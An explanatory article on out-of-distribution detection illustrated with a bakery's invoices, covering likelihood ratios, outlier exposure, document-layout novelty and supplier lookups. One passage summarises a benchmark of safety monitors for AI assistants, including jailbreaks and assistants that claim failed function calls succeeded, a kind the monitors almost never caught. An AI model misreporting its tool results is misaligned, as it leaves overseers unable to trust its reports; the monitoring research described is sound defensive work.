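Multiplying the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text's tokens gives the likelihood of the whole text, so −log p(x) can again serve as a novelty score. But longer texts have lower likelihoods regardless of topic. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used long newsgroup posts as familiar texts and short sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar ones. Likelihood from a Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that the review sentence scored as more familiar than the newsgroup post in about 99% of pairs.

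Their solution uses two models, a general base model and a copy fine-tuned on familiar texts, which means trained further on them. The score is the ratio of the likelihoods:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

In theory, the best score is a text's likelihood among unfamiliar texts divided by its likelihood among familiar ones. Nobody has a model of all unfamiliar texts, so the base model serves as a substitute, assuming that an unfamiliar text will at least be ordinary language. Text length affects both likelihoods, so its effect largely cancels out. In the newsgroup test, the ratio's AUROC was 1.000.

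Suppose the bakery fine-tunes a model on its past invoices. The dairy's long, itemised invoice has a log-likelihood of −900 under the base model and −500 under the fine-tuned one, while a one-page lease has −400 and −450. The fine-tuned model alone ranks the dairy's invoice as less familiar than the lease. The log ratio of the base likelihood to the fine-tuned likelihood is −400 for the dairy's invoice and +50 for the lease, which correctly ranks the lease as less familiar, since a higher ratio means a less familiar document. If the egg farm's invoice has log-likelihoods of −500 and −300 and the account statement has −610 and −400, their log ratios are −200 and −210, so the statement again goes unnoticed.

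The ratio did worse than likelihood alone on spam text messages, with an AUROC of 0.866 against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deliberate misspellings make spam unlike ordinary language, so the base model represents it poorly. On a collection of company emails the ratio did better, with 0.991 against 0.721. An invoice consists largely of codes, abbreviations and numbers, and a faint scan adds garbled words, so it may have more in common with the text messages than with the newsgroup posts.

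### Training on sample outliers

The scores so far use only familiar data. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2018, also uses a collection of unfamiliar examples while the classifier is training. It minimises

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

Here f(x) is the classifier's output and ℓ is cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the target. For a familiar input x, the target is its label y. For an outlier x′, the target u gives every label equal probability. The weight α sets how much the outliers count in training. If the bakery used a stack of old leases as outliers, the classifier's two probabilities for a new lease should each move towards 0.5. The lease's softmax novelty score should then rise from 0.002 towards 0.5, the maximum with two labels. A simpler variant adds the label "other" and trains the classifier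 to assign it to outliers.

### The case that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to this whole approach. OOD detection is meant to determine whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Softmax and energy scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. They argue that both kinds of score often give the wrong answer about the input's source, and that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this.

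A model can be uncertain about a familiar input. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from more than one class, so several labels are correct. Output scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A model can also label an unfamiliar input confidently, as it does with the lease. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, output scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to flag 5% of the familiar ones.

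They found the same in text. They took a model that labels whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and tested it on two other collections. Its output scores missed more than 92% of the examples in each. The result for one collection, SNLI, is weaker evidence because SNLI uses the same three labels. That makes it a covariate shift, so the model may have been right to be confident.

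Distance in feature space depends on what the network learned for its original task. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks until it classified 95% of test images correctly, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not rewarded features that distinguish them. The bakery's classifier could fail in the same way, because it does not need b for its task. If training had not produced that feature, the lease's Mahalanobis score would be 2, below the egg farm's 4.5.

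To find out how well any feature score could perform, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, but that is true only for methods that draw a straight boundary.

They then measured how much error comes from irrelevant features. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, keeping the number that worked best for the unfamiliar images being tested. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the bakery's example, dropping feature a would lower the egg farm's score from 4.5 to 0 and leave the lease at 32. But the bakery would know to drop feature a only if it knew that leases were coming.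 When the researchers picked directions that suited one unfamiliar collection, detection of other collections got worse.

They object to density models for a different reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar depend on p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, scores higher values as more unfamiliar and has an AUROC of 0.92, so improving the model of familiar data can make detection worse.

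More data does not always help either. Some methods train several models, or estimate a range of plausible ones, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. With more familiar data, this disagreement shrinks, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings covering seven datasets of images, text and documents. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only on familiar data matched them. The information was usually present in the network, but the detectors could not identify which part of it mattered.

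A score computed from familiar data alone always rests on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, so no such detector can be universal. An imperfect one can still be useful. For example, the lease's Mahalanobis score of 34 would have stopped it, even though the score is designed for the "wrong" question.

### Pretrained features and known outliers

One proposed solution is to use better features. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten different but similar classes, as the unfamiliar data. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the previous best method. The researchers scored about 0.96 themselves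 when they sorted the images by eye.

This is real progress and supports the view that the features matter more than the formula. But the gain also depended on the type of network, since a different type with the same pretraining reached only 0.82. The ten "unfamiliar" classes include cats, trucks and airplanes, which were almost certainly among the 21,000 categories, so the network had probably learned features for them. Li and colleagues also tested a much larger network pretrained on images from across the internet. On their hardest collection, even the oracle had more than 5% error, and the best ordinary score did much worse.

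A score that works well on one network may work badly on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detection methods across 56 image models and found that the particular pairing of model and method accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance. A supplier of invoice software that quotes an AUROC should therefore name the model it tested.

Another reply is that a company usually knows what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect and can train on examples. Fort and colleagues raised their AUROC from 0.96 to 0.987 using one image from each of the ten unfamiliar classes. But they tested on the same ten classes, so the result shows only that the network can recognise outliers from classes it has already seen.

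Detection works less well on outliers unlike those used in training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers labeled "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%, so the bakery's system could make more errors on the mill's redesigned invoice.

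Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared how well a detector recognizes outliers from collections seen in training and from new ones. They trained a linear detector on features of familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out images. The unfamiliar training images either included some from the same collection as the unfamiliar test images or came entirely from other collections. They compared the detector with a score that needs no outliers, log minᵢ dᵢ − log Var(dᵢ), where dᵢ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class i and Var is the variance across classes.

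| AUROC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers from the collection in the test | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Outliers only from other collections | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| No outliers | 0.89 | 0.81 |

On ImageNet, most of the apparent benefit of using outliers disappeared when the unfamiliar inputs came from a new collection. On CIFAR-100, training on outliers did worse than using none. Adding more outlier collections narrowed the gap in results between known and new collections, and the gap was still narrowing at the largest number tested. Using a set-aside collection of outliers only to choose one constant in the formula did no harm.

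These results also make the case against the standard scores less clear, because the oracle trained on the same unfamiliar collection it was tested on. Part of its lead therefore comes from recognising that collection, and no detector could do as well on inputs that nobody had foreseen.

Training on known outliers is still worthwhile for the bakery. Leases, account statements and delivery notes will keep arriving at the wrong address, and a classifier with labels for them would catch most of them. But this only makes those types of document familiar, so the bakery would still need a separate score to detect other types.

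### Agents with no fixed list of classes

A language-model agent reads an invoice and writes text or calls other software. It doesn't choose from a short list of labels, so it has no maximum softmax probability over labels and no class means. It does assign probabilities to words, but these mostly reflect how predictable the wording is. A developer can still extract features from the model, treat the whole reference set as one class, and compute a new invoice's distance from that class or its likelihood under it.

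The agent's job has to determine what counts as familiar. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a gate that learns only from requests an agent is supposed to handle. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert a model's internal numbers into a long list of features with only a few active at a time. The gate counts how often one active feature follows another from layer to layer, and gives unusual sequences a high novelty score. It was competitive with the likelihood ratio on several collections of requests. On a collection with 150 narrow categories, it did badly with the smaller of the two models tested. Many categories activated the same features, much as dogs and cats did in the classifier that knew only cats.

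Short instructions are hard for likelihood methods as well. When Zhang and colleagues applied their ratio to questions put to models specialised in mathematics or law, the AUROC was below 0.5 in four of six tests. Scoring the model's answer instead of the question gave AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.99. A model fine-tuned for mathematics tends to answer a simple factual question with pointless arithmetic, which is easier to detect than the question itself.

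Another approach is to model typical inputs and flag everything else. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to detecting harmful text, using a reference set of about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three embedding models each convert a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each model, the method computes four measures of how a new text compares with its neighbours, such as whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any reference text. A density model or a similar method then learns what the resulting 12 numbers look like for harmless text. Two of the four measures depend on the other texts in the same batch, so an invoice's score could depend on what else arrived that day.

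On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the method caught 95% of harmful texts while flagging 2.0% of harmless ones. Ganguly and colleagues compare this 2.0% with 75.2% for "the best baseline", but their results include a commercial service at 51.7%. On another collection, they compare the method's 3.5% with 61.7%, although the same service had 10.7%. The method still flagged fewer harmless texts than the service on both collections, but by smaller margins than those comparisons suggest.

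A bigger problem is that the harmless and harmful texts came from different sources. The harmless ones were mostly instructions written for AI assistants, so the method could do well just by separating tweets from instructions. Harmless tweets would have been a better control. When the harmful texts were also requests to an assistant, the results were much more mixed. Across six collections of attacks and other risky prompts, AUROCs for one version ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, and catching 95% of the harmful prompts meant flagging between 17% and 88% of the harmless ones. A harmful request in ordinary wording is still typical text, and the same can be true of a forged invoice.

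The Vendi novelty score avoids modelling density and measures how much an input adds to the diversity of a collection. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with the similarity of every pair of items, from 0 to 1, and divide each by the number of items to get Kᵢⱼ. The version of the diversity score that they use within each class is

VS = 1 / Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²

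and the novelty of x is log VS with x included minus log VS without it. Two identical invoices have a VS of 1, as if there were only one item. A third identical invoice leaves it at 1, so its novelty is 0. Adding a lease with no similarity to either of the two raises it to 1.8, a novelty of log 1.8 = 0.59.

With ImageNet as the familiar data, the full method averaged an AUROC of 0.885 across three networks, against 0.868 for the next best method. It did just as well with 1% of the training data, which would suit a company with a short invoice history. However, Pasarkar and Dieng tested it only on image classifiers, and it weights each class's novelty by the classifier's probability for that class. Only one part of the score needs no classes. It measures novelty against the whole collection, and the full score subtracts it as a correction. An agent's developer could treat all past invoices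 as a single class, but these experiments do not show how well that would work.

The approaches above try to do everything with one score. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead pair a novelty score with a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, has seven kinds of misbehaviour by AI assistants that are absent from the guard model's safety training. The combined score is

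S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They choose the largest weight λ that does not reduce detection of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they need no unfamiliar examples to set it. The novelty part averages a Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which is higher when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns lower probability to the text's tokens.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour on average, and adding a novelty score raised this to 45.7%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the share caught rose from 46% to 70%. In another comparison, a small guard model with a novelty score did at least as well as a guard model 20 times its size without one.

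The combination caught only 0.7% of the conversations in one of the seven sets, below its average. In that set, assistants claim that a function call worked when it failed, or pretend to use a function that doesn't exist. An invoice agent that reported a successful supplier lookup after the lookup had failed would be doing much the same thing.

Novelty scores also flagged harmless conversations that were unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set reduced this to 7.6% with no loss in detecting misbehaviour. A company that starts buying from abroad could expect a similar rise in false flags, and could expect to reduce them by adding a few of the new invoices to the reference set once someone has checked them.

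Feng and colleagues also found that perplexity works when many words in a text are unusual, but that averaging dilutes the signal when only a few are. This matters for invoices because a fraudster may change only the account number. Suppose an invoice from the flour mill has 400 tokens with an average surprise (negative log-probability) of 0.5, and the model has memorized the mill's ten-digit account number. If a fraudster replaces the number, the model has to guess each digit from ten options, so each has a surprise of log 10, or about 2.3. The average for the page rises only from 0.5 to 0.56, and a faint scan could easily raise it by more.

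## Detecting unfamiliar document formats

An invoice that a supplier has redesigned is much easier to detect than one on which a fraudster has replaced only the account number, because the redesign changes most of the page. The redesign matters less to the decision to pay, though, because the amount and the account stay the same.

### Words, image and positions

A detector can compare documents by their words, their images and the position of each block of text. Text-recognition software extracts the words and draws a box around each one. When the flour mill redesigns its invoice, the new logo and typeface change the image and moving the total changes the positions, but the words stay almost the same.

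How much each of these matters depends on the task. In *Do-GOOD*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) built test documents in which only one of them changes, by putting photographs behind the text, swapping words and characters to imitate recognition errors, or merging and moving text boxes. In a preliminary test, they blanked out half, three quarters and then all of the image given to LayoutLMv3, a document model that uses words, image and positions. Its accuracy at picking out fields barely changed. A detector that compares images might therefore flag the mill's new logo even though the logo doesn't affect how well the software reads the total.

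The look of a page matters more for sorting documents by type. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) compared models on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned pages in 16 classes that Gu and colleagues also used. Specialised document models consistently beat general-purpose language models, though layout and images helped less on pages of plain running text.

### Turning a layout into numbers

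In the OCBC system, the 32 × 32 grid of cells with and without text becomes a list of 1,024 ones and zeros. Jin and colleagues measure how similar two pages are by the cosine of the angle between their lists. If page A has text in n_A cells, page B has text in n_B cells, and they share n_AB of these, then

similarity = n_AB / √(n_A × n_B)

The similarity is 1 if both pages have text in exactly the same cells and 0 if they have none in common. Because the grid doesn't record the text itself, two invoices made from the same template get similar lists even when the dates, amounts and customers differ. A simple novelty score is 1 minus the new page's similarity to the closest past page.

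Jin and colleagues also calculate an effective number of similar pages from the similarities wᵢ of the 50 closest ones:

k = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This number measures how even the similarities are, regardless of how high they are. Fifty pages with a similarity of 0.5 each give k = 50, and so do fifty perfect matches. It is only informative alongside the highest similarity, which their system also records.

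Long orders are a problem for any such grid because extra lines push everything below them down the page. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023), which describes the collection of invoices that Kumar used, avoids this by grouping invoices according to the horizontal positions of their fields and ignoring the vertical ones. It also compares values that rarely change within a layout. In a random sample of 100 documents, this method assigned 72 to a group, with a precision of 86%. Nobody checked whether the other 28 had no group, so some may have had familiar layouts that the method failed to recognise.

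*SAIL* (2024) compares pictures of layouts instead. It draws each text box as a black rectangle on a blank page, crops the page to the area with text plus a small margin, and resizes it to a standard size. The similarity of two such pictures U and V with n pixels each is

L = n / ((U − V)ᵀ(U − V))

which is 1 divided by the mean squared difference between their pixels. Cropping means that a page still matches if it went through the scanner slightly off-centre. *SAIL* uses this measure to find past documents that can serve as examples for a language model, so a company could use one index of layouts both for flagging new formats and for helping the software to read them.

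A neural network can also produce the numbers that represent a page. In *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings*, Sampaio and Maxcici (2025) used eight pretrained models to turn pages into vectors, then grouped the vectors, partly so that companies could spot new templates early. Their main test used 10,000 synthetic invoices made from 50 templates. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one.

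Vectors from the image part of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, produced a perfect grouping when the grouping algorithm was given the number of templates, 50. A company can't supply that number, because a new template may arrive any day, but Gemma 3 still scored 0.98 without it. When the researchers added noise, shadows, folds and ink marks to the pages, Gemma 3's best score dropped to 0.23, while a text-only model's best score dropped from 0.86 to 0.74. On the damaged pages, no combination of model and algorithm scored above 0.21 without being given the number of templates. Image comparison should therefore work well for invoices that arrive as clean PDFs, but the egg farm's scans could look like a new template every week.

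### The mill changes its template

Suppose the bakery uses a much coarser grid, four rows by four columns. The mill's usual invoice has the mill's name at the top left, the invoice number at the top right, the bakery's address below, then the items, and the total at the bottom right. In a month with a large order, the items run into the last row. The new design puts the name and the total together at the top right. It comes from the accounting software the dairy also uses, so it resembles the dairy's invoice.

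| Row | Mill, usual | Mill, large order | Mill, new design | Dairy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | ■ ■ □ ■ | ■ ■ □ ■ | □ □ ■ ■ | □ □ ■ ■ |
| 2 | ■ □ □ □ | ■ □ □ □ | ■ ■ □ ■ | ■ ■ □ □ |
| 3 | ■ ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ ■ |
| 4 (bottom) | □ □ □ ■ | ■ ■ ■ ■ | □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ ■ |

The reference set contains the mill's usual invoice and the dairy's. The new design has text in nine cells. It shares eight of them with the dairy's invoice, for a similarity of 8/√(9 × 9) = 0.89, but only six with the mill's usual invoice, for a similarity of 0.67. The large order fills 12 cells, including all nine of the usual ones, so its similarity to the usual invoice is 9/√(9 × 12) = 0.87. The novelty scores depend on which past pages the detector searches.

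| New page | Compared with all suppliers | Compared with the mill only |
|---|---|---|
| Large order, old design | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| New design | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Compared with invoices from all suppliers, the mill's new design looks more familiar than a large order in the old design, so any threshold that flagged the redesign would also flag the large order. A threshold of 0.20 separates the two invoices when they are compared only with the mill's own.

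The low score in the first column suggests that the software will read the page correctly, since it has handled the dairy's nearly identical layout every week. The higher score in the second column means that the mill has never sent a page like this before, which is a reason to check the sender.

To compare an invoice with the same supplier's past invoices, the system first has to identify the supplier, usually from a name or tax number on the page, which a forger can copy. It also needs enough past invoices. The bakery has none from Delmar, and with only two or three examples from a supplier, an ordinary large order may look like a redesign. For such suppliers, the bakery can only compare the new invoice with those from all suppliers.

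The position of a single field can stay normal when the page as a whole does not. Jin and colleagues measure where a value sits relative to the nearest label:

z = (centre of value − centre of label) / height of label

If the mill's total is 60 points to the right of the word "Total", and that word is 10 points high, z is (6, 0). The new design moves both to the top of the page, so it gets a high page-level novelty score compared with the mill's past invoices. But z is unchanged, so the evidence that the software has picked the right number is as good as before. When the OCBC system finds no similar past pages, it compares z with the positions of that field across all past invoices, which vary so widely that the comparison can rule out only very unusual positions.

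Once an employee has checked the new invoice, the bakery can add it to the mill's past layouts, and next month's invoice should score close to 0. The bakery should remove the old layout after the mill stops using it. Otherwise, someone with a stolen copy of last year's invoice could send a forgery that matches.

### When everything looks new

In the example, the bakery already knew that the page was an invoice. Detection is harder when the system must also recognise leases and other documents that aren't invoices, because a redesigned invoice and a lease both look different from past invoices.

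*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) showed how much harder it is to classify documents from outside the archive a classifier was trained on. The pages in the RVL-CDIP dataset come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, date from 2006 or earlier, and are mostly scans of paper documents. Classifiers at the time sorted them with roughly 90% accuracy, but always on test pages from the same archive.

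The researchers collected two sets of documents from web searches and a public repository of government and legal files. RVL-CDIP-N represents a covariate shift. Its 1,002 documents are of known types, such as invoices, letters and résumés, but they come from outside the archive, and many are recent and never existed on paper. RVL-CDIP-O represents a semantic shift, with 3,415 documents of unknown types, including court documents, sheet music and timelines.

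They trained five classifiers on the archive's 320,000 training pages and used a published version of a sixth, DiT. They then measured each classifier's accuracy on the known types and how well its output scores separated known types from unknown ones. The table gives AUROCs for the energy score.

| Model | Accuracy, archive | Accuracy, new-looking | AUROC, archive vs unknown types | AUROC, new-looking vs unknown types |
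|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.933 | 0.786 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | 0.905 | 0.668 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.900 | 0.598 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| AlexNet | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.871 | 0.602 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Accuracy dropped for every model on the 57 new-looking invoices. DiT was right on 86% of them and LayoutLMv2 on only 33%. LayoutLMv2 was the only one of the six models that used words and their positions, but it relied on free text-recognition software that may have lowered its accuracy. Even on the archive, its accuracy was well below the published 95.3%.

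The last two columns matter more for novelty detection. With the archive's own pages as the familiar documents, AUROCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, and the softmax score gave similar results. The unknown documents in that test differed from the familiar ones in both type and look, so a detector could score well by separating modern pages from old ones. When the documents of known types also looked modern, only type separated the two groups, and AUROCs fell to between 0.55 and 0.75. Even with DiT, the best model, the document of a known type scored as less familiar than the document of an unknown type in about a quarter of pairs.

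A lack of scanner noise does not explain the drop in accuracy. Most of the new documents lacked this noise, so Larson and colleagues tested whether the classifiers had come to rely on it by adding artificial noise to the new-looking pages. The accuracy of five models changed by less than two percentage points, and DiT's fell further, to 0.706.

These models are old, and the image classifiers used pictures 224 pixels wide, in which most text is illegible. Better models would surely raise the accuracy figures. Confusion between a new design and a new document type is harder to eliminate, because a novelty score measures how much a page differs from past pages, and both kinds differ. A software vendor can easily report a high AUROC by testing invoices in familiar designs against documents of other types. The bakery should ask how well the detector performs when the invoices also come from new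 suppliers with new designs.

### Which models and scores detect unfamiliar documents best

Larson and colleagues tested only output scores. In 2023, Gu and colleagues compared output scores with a nearest-neighbour score on near-OOD pages from the same archive and on far-OOD receipts and posters. On the near documents, LayoutLMv3 had an AUROC of 0.68 with softmax, 0.87 with energy and 0.94 with nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour score also performed best on the far documents and with every other model they compared. Fort and colleagues had found that output scores worked well for large pretrained models of photographs, so results from photographs do not necessarily hold for documents.

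Using the position of text on the page also improved detection. With the nearest-neighbour score on near documents, RoBERTa, which uses only words, reached 0.88, while LayoutLM, which also uses their positions, reached 0.94. For a closer comparison, Gu and colleagues added a small module to RoBERTa that feeds in each word's coordinates. Their chart shows its AUROC on near documents rising from 0.87 to 0.96, although their text gives the gain as only 4.24%.

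They also tested whether pretraining on more documents makes a model better at detecting unfamiliar ones. They pretrained models on up to 11 million additional pages, without training them to sort documents by type. The extra pages considerably improved detection of posters and receipts but made almost no difference for the near documents, except with LayoutLM, which improved on both.

Training on the known document classes helped far more with unfamiliar documents that resemble those classes than with receipts. It raised the AUROC of ViT, an image model, from 0.50 (chance) to 0.89 on the similar documents, but by less than 0.01 on receipts, where ViT had already scored 0.97. A general model can probably distinguish a poster from an invoice without this training, but it needs training on the kinds of document the bakery receives to distinguish an account statement from an invoice.

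These results don't settle the problem that Larson and colleagues found, because the familiar documents in these tests all came from the original archive and none of them looked new. The AUROC of 0.94 is therefore best compared with results from the easier of the two 2022 tests.

A more recent method, described by Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues (2024) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification*, tries to improve the features before computing a distance. It starts with a trained LayoutLMv3, which contains many attention heads, small components that control how much each part of the page influences the others. The method switches off a random selection of heads and measures how similar held-out familiar documents are to their nearest neighbours in the training data. It repeats this many times, using no unfamiliar examples, and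 keeps the selections that gave the highest similarity. It then averages the features those selections produce and computes a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score from the average.

The researchers tested on two datasets. They assembled the first, FinanceDocs, from 2,640 pages of digital PDFs in ten classes, including company reports, shareholder letters and résumés. The second, Tobacco3482, is an older set of scans. The table shows the share of unfamiliar documents that each version missed with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar ones. "Averaged" is an earlier technique that averages features across the model's layers.

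| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Mahalanobis | with masking | Averaged | with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco3482, nine classes | Tobacco3482 advertisements | 15.5% | 7.1% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| FinanceDocs, nine classes | FinanceDocs résumés | 12.2% | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Tobacco3482 | FinanceDocs | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| FinanceDocs | Tobacco3482 | 54.1% | 52.2% | 35.3% | 30.2% |

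Masking reduced misses in every row, though the reduction was often smaller than the variation between training runs. On résumés, most of the improvement came from the earlier averaging technique. In the last row, masking lowered the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score from 0.898 to 0.892, although the text describes the improvement as consistent. The largest reduction in this error rate is 10% in Constantinou and colleagues' 2026 journal version, published in *Scientific Reports*, compared with 7.5% in the preprint.

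The last row also repeats the confusion from 2022 by counting every page of Tobacco3482 as unfamiliar, even though both collections contain résumés, letters and scientific papers. A model that accepts an old scanned résumé as a résumé is arguably correct, but the test counts this as a miss. FinanceDocs has no invoices, so these figures are at best a rough guide to what the bakery could expect.

### How well newer models read unseen layouts

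New layouts used to cause serious problems for automated invoice reading. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) compares language models with an older method that learned to label words from their context. On synthetic Spanish electricity bills, 91.86% of the values the older method extracted were correct when the template was in its training data, but only 67.20% were correct when it was not.

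Gómez and Sánchez gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small worked examples from three templates and tested them on three others with quite different designs. Of the values each model extracted, 95.24% were correct for Gemini and 91.50% for Mistral. The older method was tested on different unseen templates, so the large gap between its results and theirs is only approximate.

The examples improved extraction even though they came from other layouts. Gemini's F1 score was 78% without examples and 97% with them. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted values that are correct, with recall, the share of values on the page that the model finds. Without examples, precision varied with the template, from 87% on a bill laid out in tables to 78% on one with dense columns that the conversion from PDF to text had scrambled.

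A precision of 95% still leaves about three wrong values on a bill with 60 fields, but the errors cluster in certain fields. Gemini's precision was at least 99% on 62% of the fields, while both models had trouble with website addresses, phone numbers and some energy rates. Mistral also tended to invent values for fields that were missing from the page. Both models are well behind current ones, which would probably score higher, though real invoices are messier than synthetic ones.

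Smaller models can fail differently, by leaving out much of an unfamiliar page. El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, tested a compact model that converts page images into structured text. Its F1 score fell from 0.84 on a standard test to 0.37 on NoveltySet, a set of more than 10,000 pages with structures that its training data lacked. Its precision there was 0.94 but its recall was 0.26, so the text it produced was mostly right but most of the page was missing.

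The remedy was to run a separate program that finds the blocks on the page, such as tables and headings, and list them in the model's prompt. After further training with such lists, the model scored 0.92 on NoveltySet, with a recall of 0.90. The extra step increased processing time by 15%. It also reduced the share of pages on which the model repeats itself until it runs out of space, from 3.9% to 2.4% on average across seven industries. NoveltySet is private, so other researchers cannot repeat the main test, but the size of the change suggests that the problem was finding the blocks rather than reading them.

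### What a format detector is still for

If software reads new layouts nearly as well as old ones, flagging each new layout as a likely misreading mostly wastes people's time. El Hachem and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell NoveltySet pages from the training pages, using features from the improved model, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.99. The classifier had labelled examples from both collections, which a working detector would not have. Still, the model's features clearly differed between the two collections, even though the model could now read most of what was on the NoveltySet pages.

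Which check to add also depends on how the model fails. A model that skips half the page may assign high confidence scores to everything it did read. A company can catch the missing text by comparing the amount of text in the output with the amount a text-recognition program finds, or by checking that the invoice lines add up to the total. Both checks also work on familiar layouts.

A new format is still a sensible reason to check a sample. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that a new template, like a model update, trigger a fixed procedure for re-testing the software. It adds that signs of change in the inputs can prompt a review but cannot establish accuracy, which requires documents with known answers. For the mill's new design, an employee might check ten fields on each of the first three invoices. If the software always picks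 up the subtotal instead of the total, the employee will see the error on the first invoice. Occasional errors are harder to find. If each field had an independent 5% chance of error, all 30 would still be correct 21% of the time.

Sorting out foreign documents remains useful too, because better reading does nothing to stop a company from paying an account statement by mistake.

A new layout by itself is weak evidence that someone other than the supplier sent the invoice, but the evidence is stronger when something else changes at the same time. If the mill's first invoice in the new design also names a new bank account, the mill may have changed its software and its bank in the same month, or someone else may have made the invoice.

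## Detecting unknown supplier names and changed supplier details

If the mill's first redesigned invoice also names a new bank account, comparing layouts can't show who made the invoice. The bakery can instead look up the name, tax number and account in its supplier master file. Detecting unfamiliar suppliers mostly takes lookups like this and needs little machine learning.

A layout detector has to generalise from examples because nobody can list every acceptable layout. The master file, by contrast, is a complete list of approved suppliers. A tax number is either in it or not, and a number with one wrong digit is a different number. A neural network trained to recognise the bakery's suppliers would only approximate this list, and would be out of date as soon as someone added Delmar.

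Lookups are also fast. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, worked with a list of 114,230 recipients of US government contracts. Comparing every pair would take 6.5 billion comparisons, but checking one invoice against the whole list takes only 114,230. Company names are harder to match than tax numbers because the same name can be spelled in many ways.

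### One name against three suppliers

Suppose the master file lists the mill as "Hartwell Milling Inc." and an invoice arrives from "HARTWEL MILLING, INC.", with one l missing. The file also contains Hartley Mailing LLC, which mails the bakery's leaflets, and Delmar Racking Inc., which is now an approved supplier.

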